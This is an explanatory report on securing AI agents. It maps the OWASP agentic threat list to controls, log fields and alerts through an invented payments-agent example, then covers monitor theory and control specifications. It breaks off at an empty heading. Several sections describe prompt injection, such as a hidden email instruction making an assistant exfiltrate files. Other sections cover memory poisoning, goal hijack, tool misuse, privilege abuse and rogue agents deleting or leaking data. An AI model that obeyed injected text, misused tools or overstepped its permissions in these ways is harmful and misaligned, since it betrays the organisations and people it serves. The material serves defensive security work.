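# From AI agent threat catalogs to runtime controls and telemetry requirements

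## Threat catalogs, controls and telemetry for AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. Companies use agents to answer mail, write and run code, query databases and move money. Security teams need to know what can go wrong when an agent acts on bad text or has too many permissions. Threat catalogs, which are published lists of named risks or attack techniques with identifiers and descriptions, partly meet this need. A prominent example for agents is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. An engineer who reads an entry such as "Agent Goal Hijack" still has to work out which setting to change, which events to record and which condition should raise an alert.

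### How an agent acts, and how text can redirect it

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop that observes its surroundings, reasons about its objective, selects an action and feeds the result into its next decision. A standalone language model's failure often stops at the output, unless a person or another program acts on it. An agent's output can be a payment or a deleted file, and the agent's next decision then starts from that changed state.

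In an invented but ordinary example, the accounts department of a mid-sized company uses a payments agent with four tools. One reads the mailbox where suppliers send their bills, one looks up invoices in the accounting system, one issues payments through the company's bank, and one delegates checks to two other agents. A supplier checker compares bank details with the company's supplier register, and an invoice checker looks for duplicates and odd amounts. Accounts clerks give the payments agent its tasks ("pay what is due this week"), and a finance manager handles the exceptions. Unless a check fails, no person looks at a payment before the money leaves the company.

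The agent could reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server sits in front of a system such as the accounting system. When the agent's software connects, the server returns a list of the tools it offers, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The software adds this list to the text the model reads. If the model then outputs a request to look up an invoice, the software sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server, which runs the lookup and returns the result as more text for the model. By January 2026, adoption of MCP and similar protocols was near universal, including among payment vendors, according to Sotiropoulos (2026) in *Agentic Security*. MCP standardises this exchange, but the software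 and the people on either side still have to judge whether a given call is a good idea.

The operator's instructions, the clerk's request, the tool descriptions and the supplier's email all reach the model as one run of text. Developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing in the text forces a model to treat the email only as data. This allows prompt injection, in which an agent reads text as data but follows it as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker types to the agent and indirect when the text arrives through an outside source such as a web page, a document or a tool's reply.

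Sotiropoulos illustrates the indirect kind with a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider sends an employee an email containing a hidden instruction. When the employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, it instead gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them out of the company. The employee clicks on nothing suspicious, and the assistant uses the employee's own permissions throughout.

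### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community under a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes its Top 10 lists as a common baseline in security programs. OWASP's list for applications built on large language models already had an entry on "excessive agency", but the project's members felt they had to go deeper, as Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario recall in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. From February 2025, OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative published a taxonomy of agent threats and mitigations, a guide to threat modelling and advice for developers.

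The Top 10, which OWASP (2025) published on 9 December, condenses that material. In a press release the next day, OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, and a review board that included members from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Alan Turing Institute. The list is expert judgement informed by incidents. The third column below shows the case, if any, that Sotiropoulos and colleagues attached to each entry when they announced the list.

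| Entry | What goes wrong | Case named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with inherited, borrowed or excessive rights | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt, model or outside agent that the system loads is malicious or altered | GitHub MCP exploit |
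| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT code execution |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or in retrieved documents steers later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads and grows across connected agents and systems | None |
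| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent's confident output | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit database deletion |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that these are "not theoretical risks". They name a case for six of the ten, but not every named case is an attack on a victim. Sotiropoulos credits the AutoGPT case, for example, to a security firm, Positive Security. For cascading failures he offers a constructed scenario. Baek and colleagues also found uneven coverage when they reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that attacked working agents and released code, prompts or data. Those 22 concentrate on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents, with less on complex multi-agent and systemic threats.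 Baek and colleagues caution that this describes their selection and not the whole field. Still, the ten entries may not be equally well supported by evidence, even though the list gives them equal standing.

Entry names have also varied. OWASP's press release uses "Agent Behavior Hijacking" for what the list calls "Agent Goal Hijack", and Sotiropoulos's January 2026 slides use "Memory & Context Injection" in some places and the list's own "Memory & Context Poisoning" in another. The identifiers stayed the same, so they are safer to cite. They also link catalogs. For example, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications now includes mappings to the agentic list (OWASP, 2026).

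According to the security company HUMAN Security, OWASP puts two design principles ahead of the ten entries: least agency and observability. Least agency means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. ThreatLocker, another vendor, reports that this applies particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value. Least agency differs from least privilege, the much older rule that an account should have only the access it needs. If the payments agent's bank credential permits only payments, the agent satisfies least privilege, but it can still break least agency because the model alone decides whom to pay and when. To apply least agency, the company would ask whether a model needs to make that decision at all, since an ordinary program can match an invoice to an order and the agent can then draft a payment for a clerk to release.

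Sources do not always distinguish least agency from least privilege. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes least agency as granting "the narrowest capability that still completes the task", which could also define least privilege. OWASP seems to treat them as separate measures. According to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP's advice on tool misuse lists least agency alongside least privilege for tools, approval of individual actions, sandboxed execution and limits on outbound traffic.

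### Four risks in the payments agent

In a goal hijack (ASI01), an attacker redirects an agent's objective or plan. Prompt injection is the usual route, but LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* also lists deceptive tool outputs, forged messages from other agents and poisoned data. A sentence in a supplier's attachment could change the payments agent's task from "pay what is due" to "pay this account first".

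Tool misuse (ASI02) occurs when an agent causes harm with a tool it is permitted to use. Sotiropoulos describes a record-keeping tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "clean old items". A crafted input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and then mails a summary, with the affected data, to an outsider. Each step is within policy. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives an example closer to accounts work, in which an attacker tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing sensitive documents. Ambiguity can also cause tool misuse without an attacker. For example, the payments agent might read a reminder as a second bill and pay it.

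Privilege abuse (ASI03) is an agent acting with inherited, borrowed or excessive rights. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant's powerful GitHub token leaks during a handoff to a lower-privilege agent that coordinates tasks. An attacker who could not reach the coding assistant then asks the coordinating agent to make a private repository public. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The same could happen if the payments agent passed its bank credential to the invoice checker along with the task. The invoice checker only needs to read invoices, but anyone able to mislead it could then move money. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) puts privilege risks first among its five groups of risks.

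A cascading failure (ASI08) is a single fault that spreads and grows across connected agents and systems. In the scenario from Sotiropoulos, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defence agents accept its alert as authoritative and start shutting down services, causing an outage without any attack. In the accounts department, the supplier checker could wrongly mark a changed bank account as verified. The payments agent would then pay every invoice due that week into that account, and the invoice checker, which compares new amounts with past payments, would be relying on a false payment history.

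One incident can fall under several of these headings. An email that redirects the payments agent to a fraudulent account is a goal hijack, and the transfer that follows is tool misuse. The separate names are still useful because they direct attention to different parts of the system: the text that reaches the model, the limits on each tool call, the credentials, and the links between agents.

### Risk, control, setting, record and alert

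Engineers need five kinds of statement to turn a catalog entry into a working defence, and everyday security writing often confuses them. A risk describes a harm. A control is a measure that prevents, limits, detects or helps recover from a harmful event. A configuration requirement states a control as a setting whose value someone can check. Telemetry is the records a running system emits about its own events, and a telemetry requirement specifies which events and fields the system must record, where, for how long and with what protection. A detection rule is a condition on those records that raises an alert.

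| Kind of statement | Example for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Risk | Text in a supplier's email leads the agent to pay an attacker's account (ASI01) |
| Control | The agent can pay only bank accounts that staff have verified |
| Configuration requirement | The payment tool's list of permitted destinations equals the verified accounts in the supplier register; the default for any other account is "deny" |
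| Telemetry requirement | For every payment request, the payment service records the time, agent, task, invoice, destination account, the emails read during the task, and whether it allowed the request; it keeps the records for a year where the agent cannot alter them |
| Detection rule | Alert when the agent requests a payment to an unlisted account, even if the payment service refuses it |

The published summaries mostly stop at the second row. LatticeFlow AI pairs goal hijack with four controls, one of which is to treat all natural-language inputs as untrusted. Two teams could each claim to have done this without having a single setting in common. Sotiropoulos advises defenders to log everything with provenance (a record of where each item came from), which is sound advice but doesn't specify which fields to log. Palo Alto Networks recommends monitoring for abnormal tool usage, but a detection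 rule would also need a definition of "abnormal".

Anthropic suggests that security chiefs ask whether they can tell agent actions from user actions in the logs. This question is closer to a requirement, since an auditor can answer it with yes or no. For the payments agent, the answer would be no if the agent logged in to the bank under a clerk's name, and every later investigation would start without knowing which of the two had acted.

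### Where the practice comes from

Security teams faced the same gap between named threats and settings long before agents existed. In 2005 NIST published Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of controls for US federal information systems. Each control has an identifier, such as AC-2 for account management, AC-6 for least privilege and AU-3 for the content of audit records. In 2013 MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, began ATT&CK, a catalog of techniques that intruders have used against real networks, and opened it to the public in 2015. Technique T1078, Valid Accounts, covers intruders who get in with genuine credentials.

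For some years each organisation had to decide for itself which controls addressed which techniques. In 2020 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE's foundation ran with member companies, published mappings between the two catalogs. One row pairs the technique Valid Accounts with the account management control. A defender can learn from it that good account management helps against stolen credentials, but not how many days an account can sit idle before it should be disabled. NIST deliberately leaves such values for each organisation to set.

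Agent mappings use this method too, but the problem is harder. An ATT&CK technique is usually a fairly specific act, while an entry such as Agent Goal Hijack covers many acts through many channels, so someone has to break it down before attaching any control to it. Logs also need to record more. In the EchoLeak case, the user was genuine, the assistant was the company's own and the permissions were in order, so a log of who opened which file would have looked normal. An investigator would also have needed to know what the assistant had read just before it acted.

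## How a named risk becomes settings, log fields and alerts

To turn a catalog entry into a setting, an engineer first has to work out how the threat it describes would appear in a particular system. The full method has nine steps, drawn from threat modelling, control mapping and detection engineering.

1. List the agent's tools, data, identities and connections.
2. Decide which catalog entries apply.
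3. Rewrite each of those entries as a sequence of observable events that ends in harm.
4. Choose the event to block and the event to detect.
5. Write the control as a setting with a checkable value.
6. List the fields an investigator needs to decide whether the event was legitimate.
7. Write the detection rule and the response.
8. Write a test that should fail without the control.
9. Record the residual risk (the harm that remains possible when every control works as stated) and its owner.

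Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) can serve as the example. Suppose the payments agent has a notes store, where it saves facts about suppliers during one task and reads them in later ones.

### Steps 1 to 4: from the inventory to a chain of events

The inventory for the payments agent lists its four tools, the bank credential, the two checking agents and the notes store. For each item, the team records who owns it, whether the agent can change it, and whether an outsider can put text into it. Outsiders can put text into the notes store, even though it looks internal, because the agent fills it partly from suppliers' emails.

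Mistakes at this stage affect everything built on it. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, describe software that checks each of an agent's actions against rules on roles, data, budgets and approvals. They point out that such software can let an unsafe action through by deciding wrongly or by deciding correctly on wrong facts. In their test, 44 of 842 rule-breaking events got through, which they attribute to wrong facts such as mislabelled documents, missing risk tags and out-of-date service records. They wrote the workload themselves, so the rate may not apply to other systems.

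In step 2, the team checks each catalog entry against the inventory. ASI06 applies to the payments agent because of the notes store. Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) does not, because the agent cannot run code. The team should record that reason so that a later engineer knows to reopen the question if someone adds a spreadsheet-scripting tool.

Step 3 replaces the entry's general description with events that leave a trace. "The agent believes a false note" is no use here, because no outside software can observe it. One chain for the payments agent runs as follows:

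1. A supplier emails that, by agreement with the finance manager, its invoices need no duplicate check.
2. The agent reads the email.
3. The agent saves the claim as a note about that supplier.
4. A week later, a new task loads the note.
5. The agent requests payment of a second copy of an old invoice without asking the invoice checker.
6. The payment service sends the money to the supplier's genuine account.

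The list of permitted bank accounts from the earlier example would not stop this payment, because staff have verified the account. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives another case where the sequence matters. An agent reads a sensitive document and then sends a message to someone outside the company. Policy permits both calls, so software that checks each call separately will miss the leak.

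For step 4, event 5 is the best place to block. A false instruction could reach the agent through an email, an attachment or a note, but every route to this loss goes through a payment request. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) makes the same case for its policy software, which limits the harmful action whether or not the preceding prompt injection succeeded. The block should cover every way of moving money, not only the "pay invoice" tool. Tallam warns that an approval rule tied to one named action fails when the agent reaches the same result through a different action.

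Event 3 is better for detection because a week can pass between the note and the payment. Blocking also requires an interception point, a moment when outside software can inspect an event and stop it.

### Steps 5 to 7: setting, fields and rule

*Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) is a starting point for step 5, with controls, detection ideas and governance checkpoints for each risk. For ASI06 it recommends a time-to-live for stored memories, which is a good idea, but an auditor can't check it until someone picks a number. "The store deletes notes after 30 days" is a setting an auditor can check. Another is "the payment service refuses any request without an unused pass that the invoice checker issued in the last 24 hours for the same invoice number and amount". This second setting belongs in the payment service, where the agent cannot change it.

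The fields in step 6 follow from what an investigator would ask about a refused payment, namely which task requested it, which notes that task had loaded, and where those notes came from. The payment record therefore needs the task and the decision, the task record needs the identifiers of the notes, and each note needs the identifier of the message behind it. Without that last field, the investigator can read the note but cannot tell a clerk's instruction from a supplier's trick. Tripathi and colleagues list similar evidence for memory poisoning, including the source's identifier and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the retrieved text. Their software gathers evidence on both allowed and refused actions. The accounts department would need both, since it has to recover payments that were allowed.

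Detection rules trade off false alarms against missed attacks. SpecterOps' *Detection Spectrum* (2020) illustrates this with Kerberoasting, a way of stealing service-account passwords on Windows networks. A rule that matches the name of one well-known tool, Invoke-Kerberoast, almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses an attacker who renames the tool or uses another. A keyword rule for phrases such as "no duplicate check" would have the same weakness, since a supplier can reword the claim.

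The accounts department could use two rules. A precise rule sends an alert whenever the payment service refuses a request for lack of a valid pass. A broad rule lists every note that came from an outside message for weekly review. When the precise rule fires, staff suspend the agent's payment tool, quarantine any notes from the same source, and recheck the payments made by tasks that loaded those notes.

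Each rule also depends on assumptions, which Palantir's *alerting detection strategy framework* covers under the heading "Blind Spots and Assumptions". One of its examples assumes that the monitoring software is running and records the start of each process. The weekly review assumes that the agent saves text only in the notes store.

### Steps 8 and 9: test and residual risk

A test should show that this control stops the harm. In a copy of the system with a dummy bank, the team plants the false note, resubmits an old invoice and checks that the payment is refused. The team then turns the setting off and repeats the run. If the payment still fails, something else is blocking it, so the first result doesn't show that the control works.

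A language model's output varies from run to run, and the agent may not act on the note. The team should therefore also send the bad payment request directly to the payment service, which responds the same way each time. Tripathi and colleagues sketch a test of this kind, in which a user with a read-only role asks for a record to be deleted. The test passes only if the software refuses, identifies the rule that failed and logs the refusal. They keep failed cases as permanent tests so that a later change can't reintroduce a failure unnoticed.

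Some risk will remain. The invoice checker might pass a duplicate with a new number and a slightly different amount. Filtering the notes would help, but filters also miss things. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, 79 of 86 attempts to write poisoned memories were stopped, and the misses were mostly text whose harmful meaning an exact filter did not catch. The team writes down the remaining risk and names a person who accepts it or pays for a further control.

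### The mapping record

One record holds the result for one pair of risk and control.

| Part of the record | Entry for the duplicate payment |
|---|---|
| Catalog identifier and version | ASI06, OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, December 2025 |
| Relation | The control prevents event 5 |
| Rationale | A false note can lead the agent to skip the duplicate check, so the payment service looks for the result itself |
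| Setting | Unused pass required for each payment; same invoice number and amount; maximum age 24 hours |
| Fields | Payment: time, task, invoice, amount, pass, decision. Task: notes loaded. Note: time, writing task, source message |
| Detection rule | Alert on any refusal for a missing, used or expired pass |
| Test | Planted note and repeated invoice: refusal and alert. Setting off: payment goes through |
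| Residual risk | Disguised duplicates that the invoice checker passes |
| Owner | Head of finance systems |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if anyone adds a tool or a memory store |

Working systems often record much less. *ADR* (2026) presents a system for detecting attacks on companies' agents. The system's repository lists 17 techniques, each with an identifier, a name and detection guidance. These are enough for the system to decide what evidence to gather and how to weigh it, but an auditor couldn't use them to find out which setting addresses a technique, who is responsible for it, or when anyone last tested it.

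Parts of the record have standard formats. NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer* defines a machine-readable mapping between control documents, with fields for the method, rationale, status, confidence score and responsible parties. A rendering of the schema by lmodel also has fields for summarising the gaps on each side of the mapping.

Gemara, a model from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), sorts compliance work into seven layers. *ADR: 0014*, a design decision proposed by jpower, keeps the link from a control to its threats in the control catalog, because a control without its threats "loses its design rationale". Links to documents by other authors go into a separate mapping file, where the mapper states the relationship and its strength. The same split would suit a company that maintains its own controls but not OWASP's list.

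### Why "related to" is too weak

The relation is the part of a record that mappers most easily leave vague. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) observe in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477) that many mappings do not characterise it at all. In their example, someone has marked a standard's "Identity Governance" control as related to NIST's account management control, AC-2. The reader cannot tell whether the two are equivalent, overlap, or one is a component or precondition of the other. An auditor with evidence for the first control therefore has no grounds for accepting it as evidence for the second. Such a mapping would also be hard to prove wrong, because most security controls are related in some way.

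IR 8477 offers five relations from set theory. The right-hand column below shows what an auditor could infer from each relation if it compares the two documents' requirements.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | If the company meets A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content, perhaps in different words | It meets B |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B and more | It meets B |
| Subset of | B contains everything in A and more | It meets part of B; the rest needs checking |
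| Intersects with | A and B overlap, and each has content that the other lacks | It meets part of B; someone must work out which part |
| No relationship | A and B do not overlap | This is no evidence about B |

The mapper must also state whether the comparison is based on the requirements' wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic) or the result of carrying them out (functional), because the basis can reverse the answer. NIST's OSCAL documentation compares "Implement TLS" with "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above", where TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The first is a subset of the second by wording, because the second repeats it and adds a condition. It is a superset by function, because four versions of TLS satisfy it and only two satisfy the second. An auditor who saw "superset" without the basis, and read it as in the table, would accept a system running TLS 1.0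 as meeting the stricter rule.

Set relations work best between similar things, such as the entries of two risk lists. They make little sense between a risk and a control, since a duplicate check isn't a subset of memory poisoning. Scarfone and colleagues have a second style for items that differ in kind but are closely connected. In this style, one item supports another by being an example of how to achieve it, an integral part of it, or something that must precede it. For the payments agent, labelling each note with its source message must precede quarantining notes by source. Deleting notes after 30 days is one example of how to limit the damage from a false note.

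Even this second style lacks some of what an agent mapping needs. Scarfone and colleagues limit their method to ideas expressed in prose and exclude individual configuration settings. They also say that it cannot map a technology's components to catalogued threats and countermeasures, although mappers can define a custom style. A mapping from risks to controls can use the verbs that define a control, such as "prevents" or "detects", and name the event each verb applies to.

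The verbs matter when someone counts coverage, the share of a catalog's entries for which a mapping names at least one measure. Tripathi and colleagues treat a risk as mapped if any control enforces a rule against it, monitors it or records evidence of it, so a company that only kept logs could score 100 percent. They acknowledge this: "Coverage is not proof of security." If each record uses a specific verb, readers can count the risks that a control blocks separately from those the company would only read about afterwards.

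### Shared controls and shared failures

Mappings between risks and controls are many-to-many. Requiring a pass from the invoice checker helps against the poisoned note (ASI06), an email that tells the agent to pay at once (ASI01), and a reminder that the agent mistakes for a second bill (ASI02). ASI06 also needs several controls, because a false note about payment terms would cause a different loss. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to include only the strongest direct relationships, since including every tenuous one would make the mapping too large to be useful.

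Sharing a control across threats saves work but concentrates risk. In Tallam's architecture, a single layer decides on every action, and one checkpoint, where the agent forms its plan, is a main defence against four of the seven threats listed. The threat list assumes that nobody has compromised the deciding layer. A table with all seven rows filled in could therefore suggest seven separate defences when most of them depend on one component.

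The arithmetic of residual risk can hide the same problem. Tripathi and colleagues estimate how much of a threat remains by multiplying together the share that each control misses:

remaining exposure = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

Here e₁ is the effectiveness of the first control, e₂ that of the second, and so on. Two controls that each stop 90 percent of attempts would let through 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, but only if they fail independently. If both rely on the same payment history and fail when it is wrong, they miss the same attempts and 10 percent get through.

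A company can look for controls that share a dependency by adding a field to each record for what the control depends on, such as a data source, service or credential, and sorting by that field. In the accounts department, many controls would probably rely on the payment history. A daily payment limit set at the bank would be a useful addition because it doesn't depend on the company's own data.

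### Which risks to map first

Few teams can write full records for every chain at once, so they need to rank the chains. The most useful measures are harm, the worst loss that one completed chain can cause, and reach, the number of accounts, systems or later tasks that one event can affect. The false note about duplicate checks costs the company one invoice at a time and affects one supplier until the note expires. A wrongly verified bank account could divert every payment due that week, so its record should be written first.

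Likelihood belongs in the ranking as well, but it is harder to estimate. Tripathi and colleagues score a risk as likelihood times impact times remaining exposure, and suggest updating the likelihood as evidence comes in. The team writes its initial guess as a number of imaginary trials, then adds the results of real ones. If it begins with one success in ten and the attack then succeeds twice in 40 tests, the new estimate is (1 + 2) / (10 + 40), or 6 percent. However, the tests cover only the attacks the testers thought of, and a real attacker may try something else. Tripathi and colleagues use the score only to rank actions that the fixed rules already permit, never to override a rule. The same caution makes sense here, because a low likelihood estimate is a poor reason to leave a very damaging chain unblocked.

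### Starting from the catalog or from the system

Critics worry that threat catalogs encourage box-ticking, where a team writes something beside each of the ten entries but never asks what its own agent could do to the business. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* notes that governance documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework set control objectives without prescribing a mechanism. Governance standards therefore allow this kind of box-ticking.

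The alternative is to begin with the system. An older version of the Gemara documentation recommends assessing a technology's capabilities, then identifying threats to those capabilities, and only then writing controls. The playbook in *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways attackers can reach agents, starts with the agent's capabilities, its likely adversaries and the worst outcomes, then uses them to choose controls and set targets for tests. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises security teams to build their first detections from threat models of their own environment, with MITRE's ATT&CK as a common language. All three are professional advice, not experimental results, but the reasoning is sound. A reader could not work out from ASI06 alone how a duplicate invoice might be paid to a genuine supplier, because that requires knowing what the notes store holds and what the invoice checker is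 for.

A system-first model has a weakness too, because it contains only the threats someone thought to include. Tallam's seven threats follow the agent's operation from what it reads to the evidence it leaves. They include audit opacity, where nobody can reconstruct what an agent did, which has no separate entry in OWASP's ten. OWASP has entries for memory poisoning and cascading failures, which are missing from Tallam's list. Tallam says the list isn't exhaustive. A team that relied on either list alone would miss a risk that other specialists thought worth naming.

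It is better to start from the system and use the catalog as a check. Before opening the catalog, the team takes the inventory and writes down the worst outcomes it can think of. It then reads the entries to find what it missed, and uses their identifiers so that other people can compare its work with theirs. A team determined to tick boxes can still do so, but the test in step 8 is a stronger safeguard because a control that was documented but never implemented will fail it.

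## What a runtime monitor can enforce and record

The mapping record for the payments agent assumes that the payment service can recognise a bad request and refuse it before any money moves. There are policies that no software can enforce this way. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. The result applies to agents too, because the software around an agent also inspects steps and stops some of them.

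### Policies that fail at a definite step

Schneider describes a run as a sequence of steps. A monitor observes one run, and only as far as that run has gone. It has no information about later steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. An enforceable policy must therefore judge each run separately, and a run that breaks the policy must do so at a definite step, after which nothing can put it right. If P is the set of acceptable runs and σ is a run outside it, then:

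σ ∉ P ⇒ for some step i, σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every τ

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ, and τ is any way the run could continue. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property. "Pay only verified accounts" is a safety property because a run breaks it as soon as the agent requests a payment to an unverified account.

Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads one. It then halts the program at any attempt to send. The agent version, "no external message after reading confidential data", works the same way if documents carry labels. Once the payments agent opens a document labelled confidential, the monitor blocks its messages to addresses outside the company. This would stop the leak in Tallam's example, where policy permits reading and sending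 individually.

Schneider lists conditions that such a monitor depends on, and agents make all of them harder to meet. The monitor must receive every relevant step, but a program may have many ways to send a message, including obscure ones such as the free-text reference on the payments agent's bank transfers. The agent must not be able to change the monitor's state, and the monitor must be able to stop the step in question. The agent may also save a confidential figure in the notes store and load it in a new task the next week. A monitor that starts each task afresh will then treat the agent as having read nothing confidential, so the confidentiality label must be stored and loaded with the note.

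The rule is also stricter than what the company wants, which is that no confidential fact influences an outgoing message. A monitor cannot enforce exactly that, because it would have to compare several runs to determine whether the message would have been different had the file been different. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy, which guarantees that no such flow occurs. Under the stricter rule, the agent cannot send a supplier even a harmless reply after opening a confidential contract.

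### Why a monitor cannot enforce the user's goal

The monitor also cannot enforce "the agent pursues the clerk's goal." The goal does not appear among the steps, so the monitor has nothing to compare them with. Even with a perfect written statement of the goal, the monitor would have to determine whether a supplier's email caused a payment, which depends on what the agent would have done without the email. A goal such as "pay every invoice that is due" is also never violated at a definite step, because the agent could always pay later.

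If a task has a deadline, a monitor can detect that the task is late but cannot keep it from being late, because halting a program does not stop time, as Schneider points out. For an overdue invoice, the company needs an alert and a person who can pay it.

For goal hijack, engineers have to enforce a proxy, which is a rule about visible events that a hijacked agent would probably break. One example is a rule that allows payments only to accounts on the verified list. A proxy can block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. This rule refuses a genuine first payment to a supplier whom staff have not yet verified, and it lets a hijacked agent pay a verified supplier three weeks early. The record should list the second error as a residual risk.

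Several monitors can run together, with a step going ahead only if all of them permit it. Adding a monitor therefore never weakens the others, though it may block more legitimate work. Researchers have since proved that monitors that can also suppress or insert steps can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For example, such a monitor might hold a payment until the matching bookkeeping entry arrives and then release both. It still could not detect whether the agent had adopted an attacker's goal.

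### Two specifications for intercepting an agent's actions

A runtime monitor needs interception points in the agent's host, the ordinary software that runs the model and its tools. A rule in the agent's instructions does not count as a monitor because, as Microsoft observes, the model reads it alongside text that an attacker may control. Most agent frameworks offer some interception points, but each does so differently, so a company with three frameworks has to write each policy three times.

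Two separate open specifications with the same initials are meant to fix this. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) reports that the OWASP Agent Control Standard became public at version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026. Fogel works for Pillar Security, one of the standard's founding contributors. The standard is now part of OWASP's GenAI Security Project. Microsoft (2026) announced the Microsoft Agent Control Specification on 2 June.

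| | Microsoft Agent Control Specification | OWASP Agent Control Standard, v0.1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Where checks can run | Eight points: startup, user input, before and after a model call, before and after a tool call, final output, shutdown | Hooks that include session start and end, user messages, tool calls, memory reads and writes, knowledge retrieval, creation of sub-agents, and responses |
| What decides | A policy engine that the host calls | A separate program, the "Guardian Agent" |
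| Possible verdicts | Allow, warn, deny, escalate | Permit, deny, modify, ask, defer |
| Records | Telemetry that omits prompts and tool arguments by default | An optional profile that uses OpenTelemetry and OCSF |

The difference over memory matters for the duplicate-payment example because Microsoft's eight points do not include one for it. The check before a tool call covers notes that the payments agent saves through a tool, but it will miss notes that the framework saves by itself.

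Under Microsoft's specification, the host calls the policy engine with a standard set of facts called the canonical policy input. This includes the interception point, the item under review (such as a tool call's arguments), the tool's security labels, any classifier results and a "snapshot" of the wider context. In Microsoft's example, a policy denies an email agent's request to email an outside recipient, and the same policy file gives the same verdict in Python and Node programs.

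The policy engine keeps no memory of the session, so the snapshot must contain all the information the policy needs about earlier steps. In Schneider's terms, the host holds the monitor's state. If the host leaves the confidential document out of the snapshot, the policy will apply its rule correctly and still allow the outgoing message. The specification is fail-closed, meaning it blocks the action when a policy or an evidence source fails. A policy author should extend this to missing facts by denying the call whenever the list of documents read is absent, since an absent list is easy to confuse with an empty one.

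Published descriptions of the verdicts vary. The documentation for Microsoft's software package adds a fifth decision, "transform", to the four in the announcement. TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* lists only allow, deny and modify for the OWASP standard, while Fogel lists five verdicts. A detection rule that counts only denials would miss actions the monitor rewrote, so the rule's author should use the verdicts of the installed version.

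The OWASP standard's layers matter more for telemetry. Fogel explains that the simplest deployment implements only a small mandatory core, while observability, a live inventory, data-lineage tracking and signatures are optional profiles. A product could therefore conform to the v0.1.0 core and block actions properly without emitting a trace of any action. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard* lists visibility into what agents did and why as an aim, but that doesn't oblige a vendor to emit anything. It would be a poor telemetry requirement to ask only that a product support the standard. A better one would name the version and the observability profile, and require a trace event for every hook, with its verdict. A tester can check this by triggering each hook once and counting the events.

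### Agent bills of materials

An agent bill of materials is a machine-readable list of an agent's models, tools, servers, memory stores and data sources. Software companies already publish such lists for ordinary programs, whose parts mostly stay the same between releases. An agent's parts can change while it runs, for example when an MCP server offers a new tool, so the OWASP standard calls for a live list. The README of *Agent Control Standard*, a public copy of the project's repository, describes plans to express this list in the existing inventory formats CycloneDX, SPDX and SWID.

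The list provides a current inventory for step 1 of the mapping method, and a monitor can use it to alert when the agent loads a component that nobody has approved. For the payments agent, each inventory entry should include the tool's name and a hash of its description, because the model reads the description and a server could change it after approval. If every log entry also includes the inventory's version number, an investigator can find out which tools the agent had on the day of a bad payment.

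The bill-of-materials part of the standard was unfinished at launch. A release carried by CIO Influence lists it as a current workstream, and the README leaves detailed requirements for the three formats to a later version. A bill of materials would also miss a change in what a tool does if the server kept the tool's name and description the same.

### OpenTelemetry and OCSF

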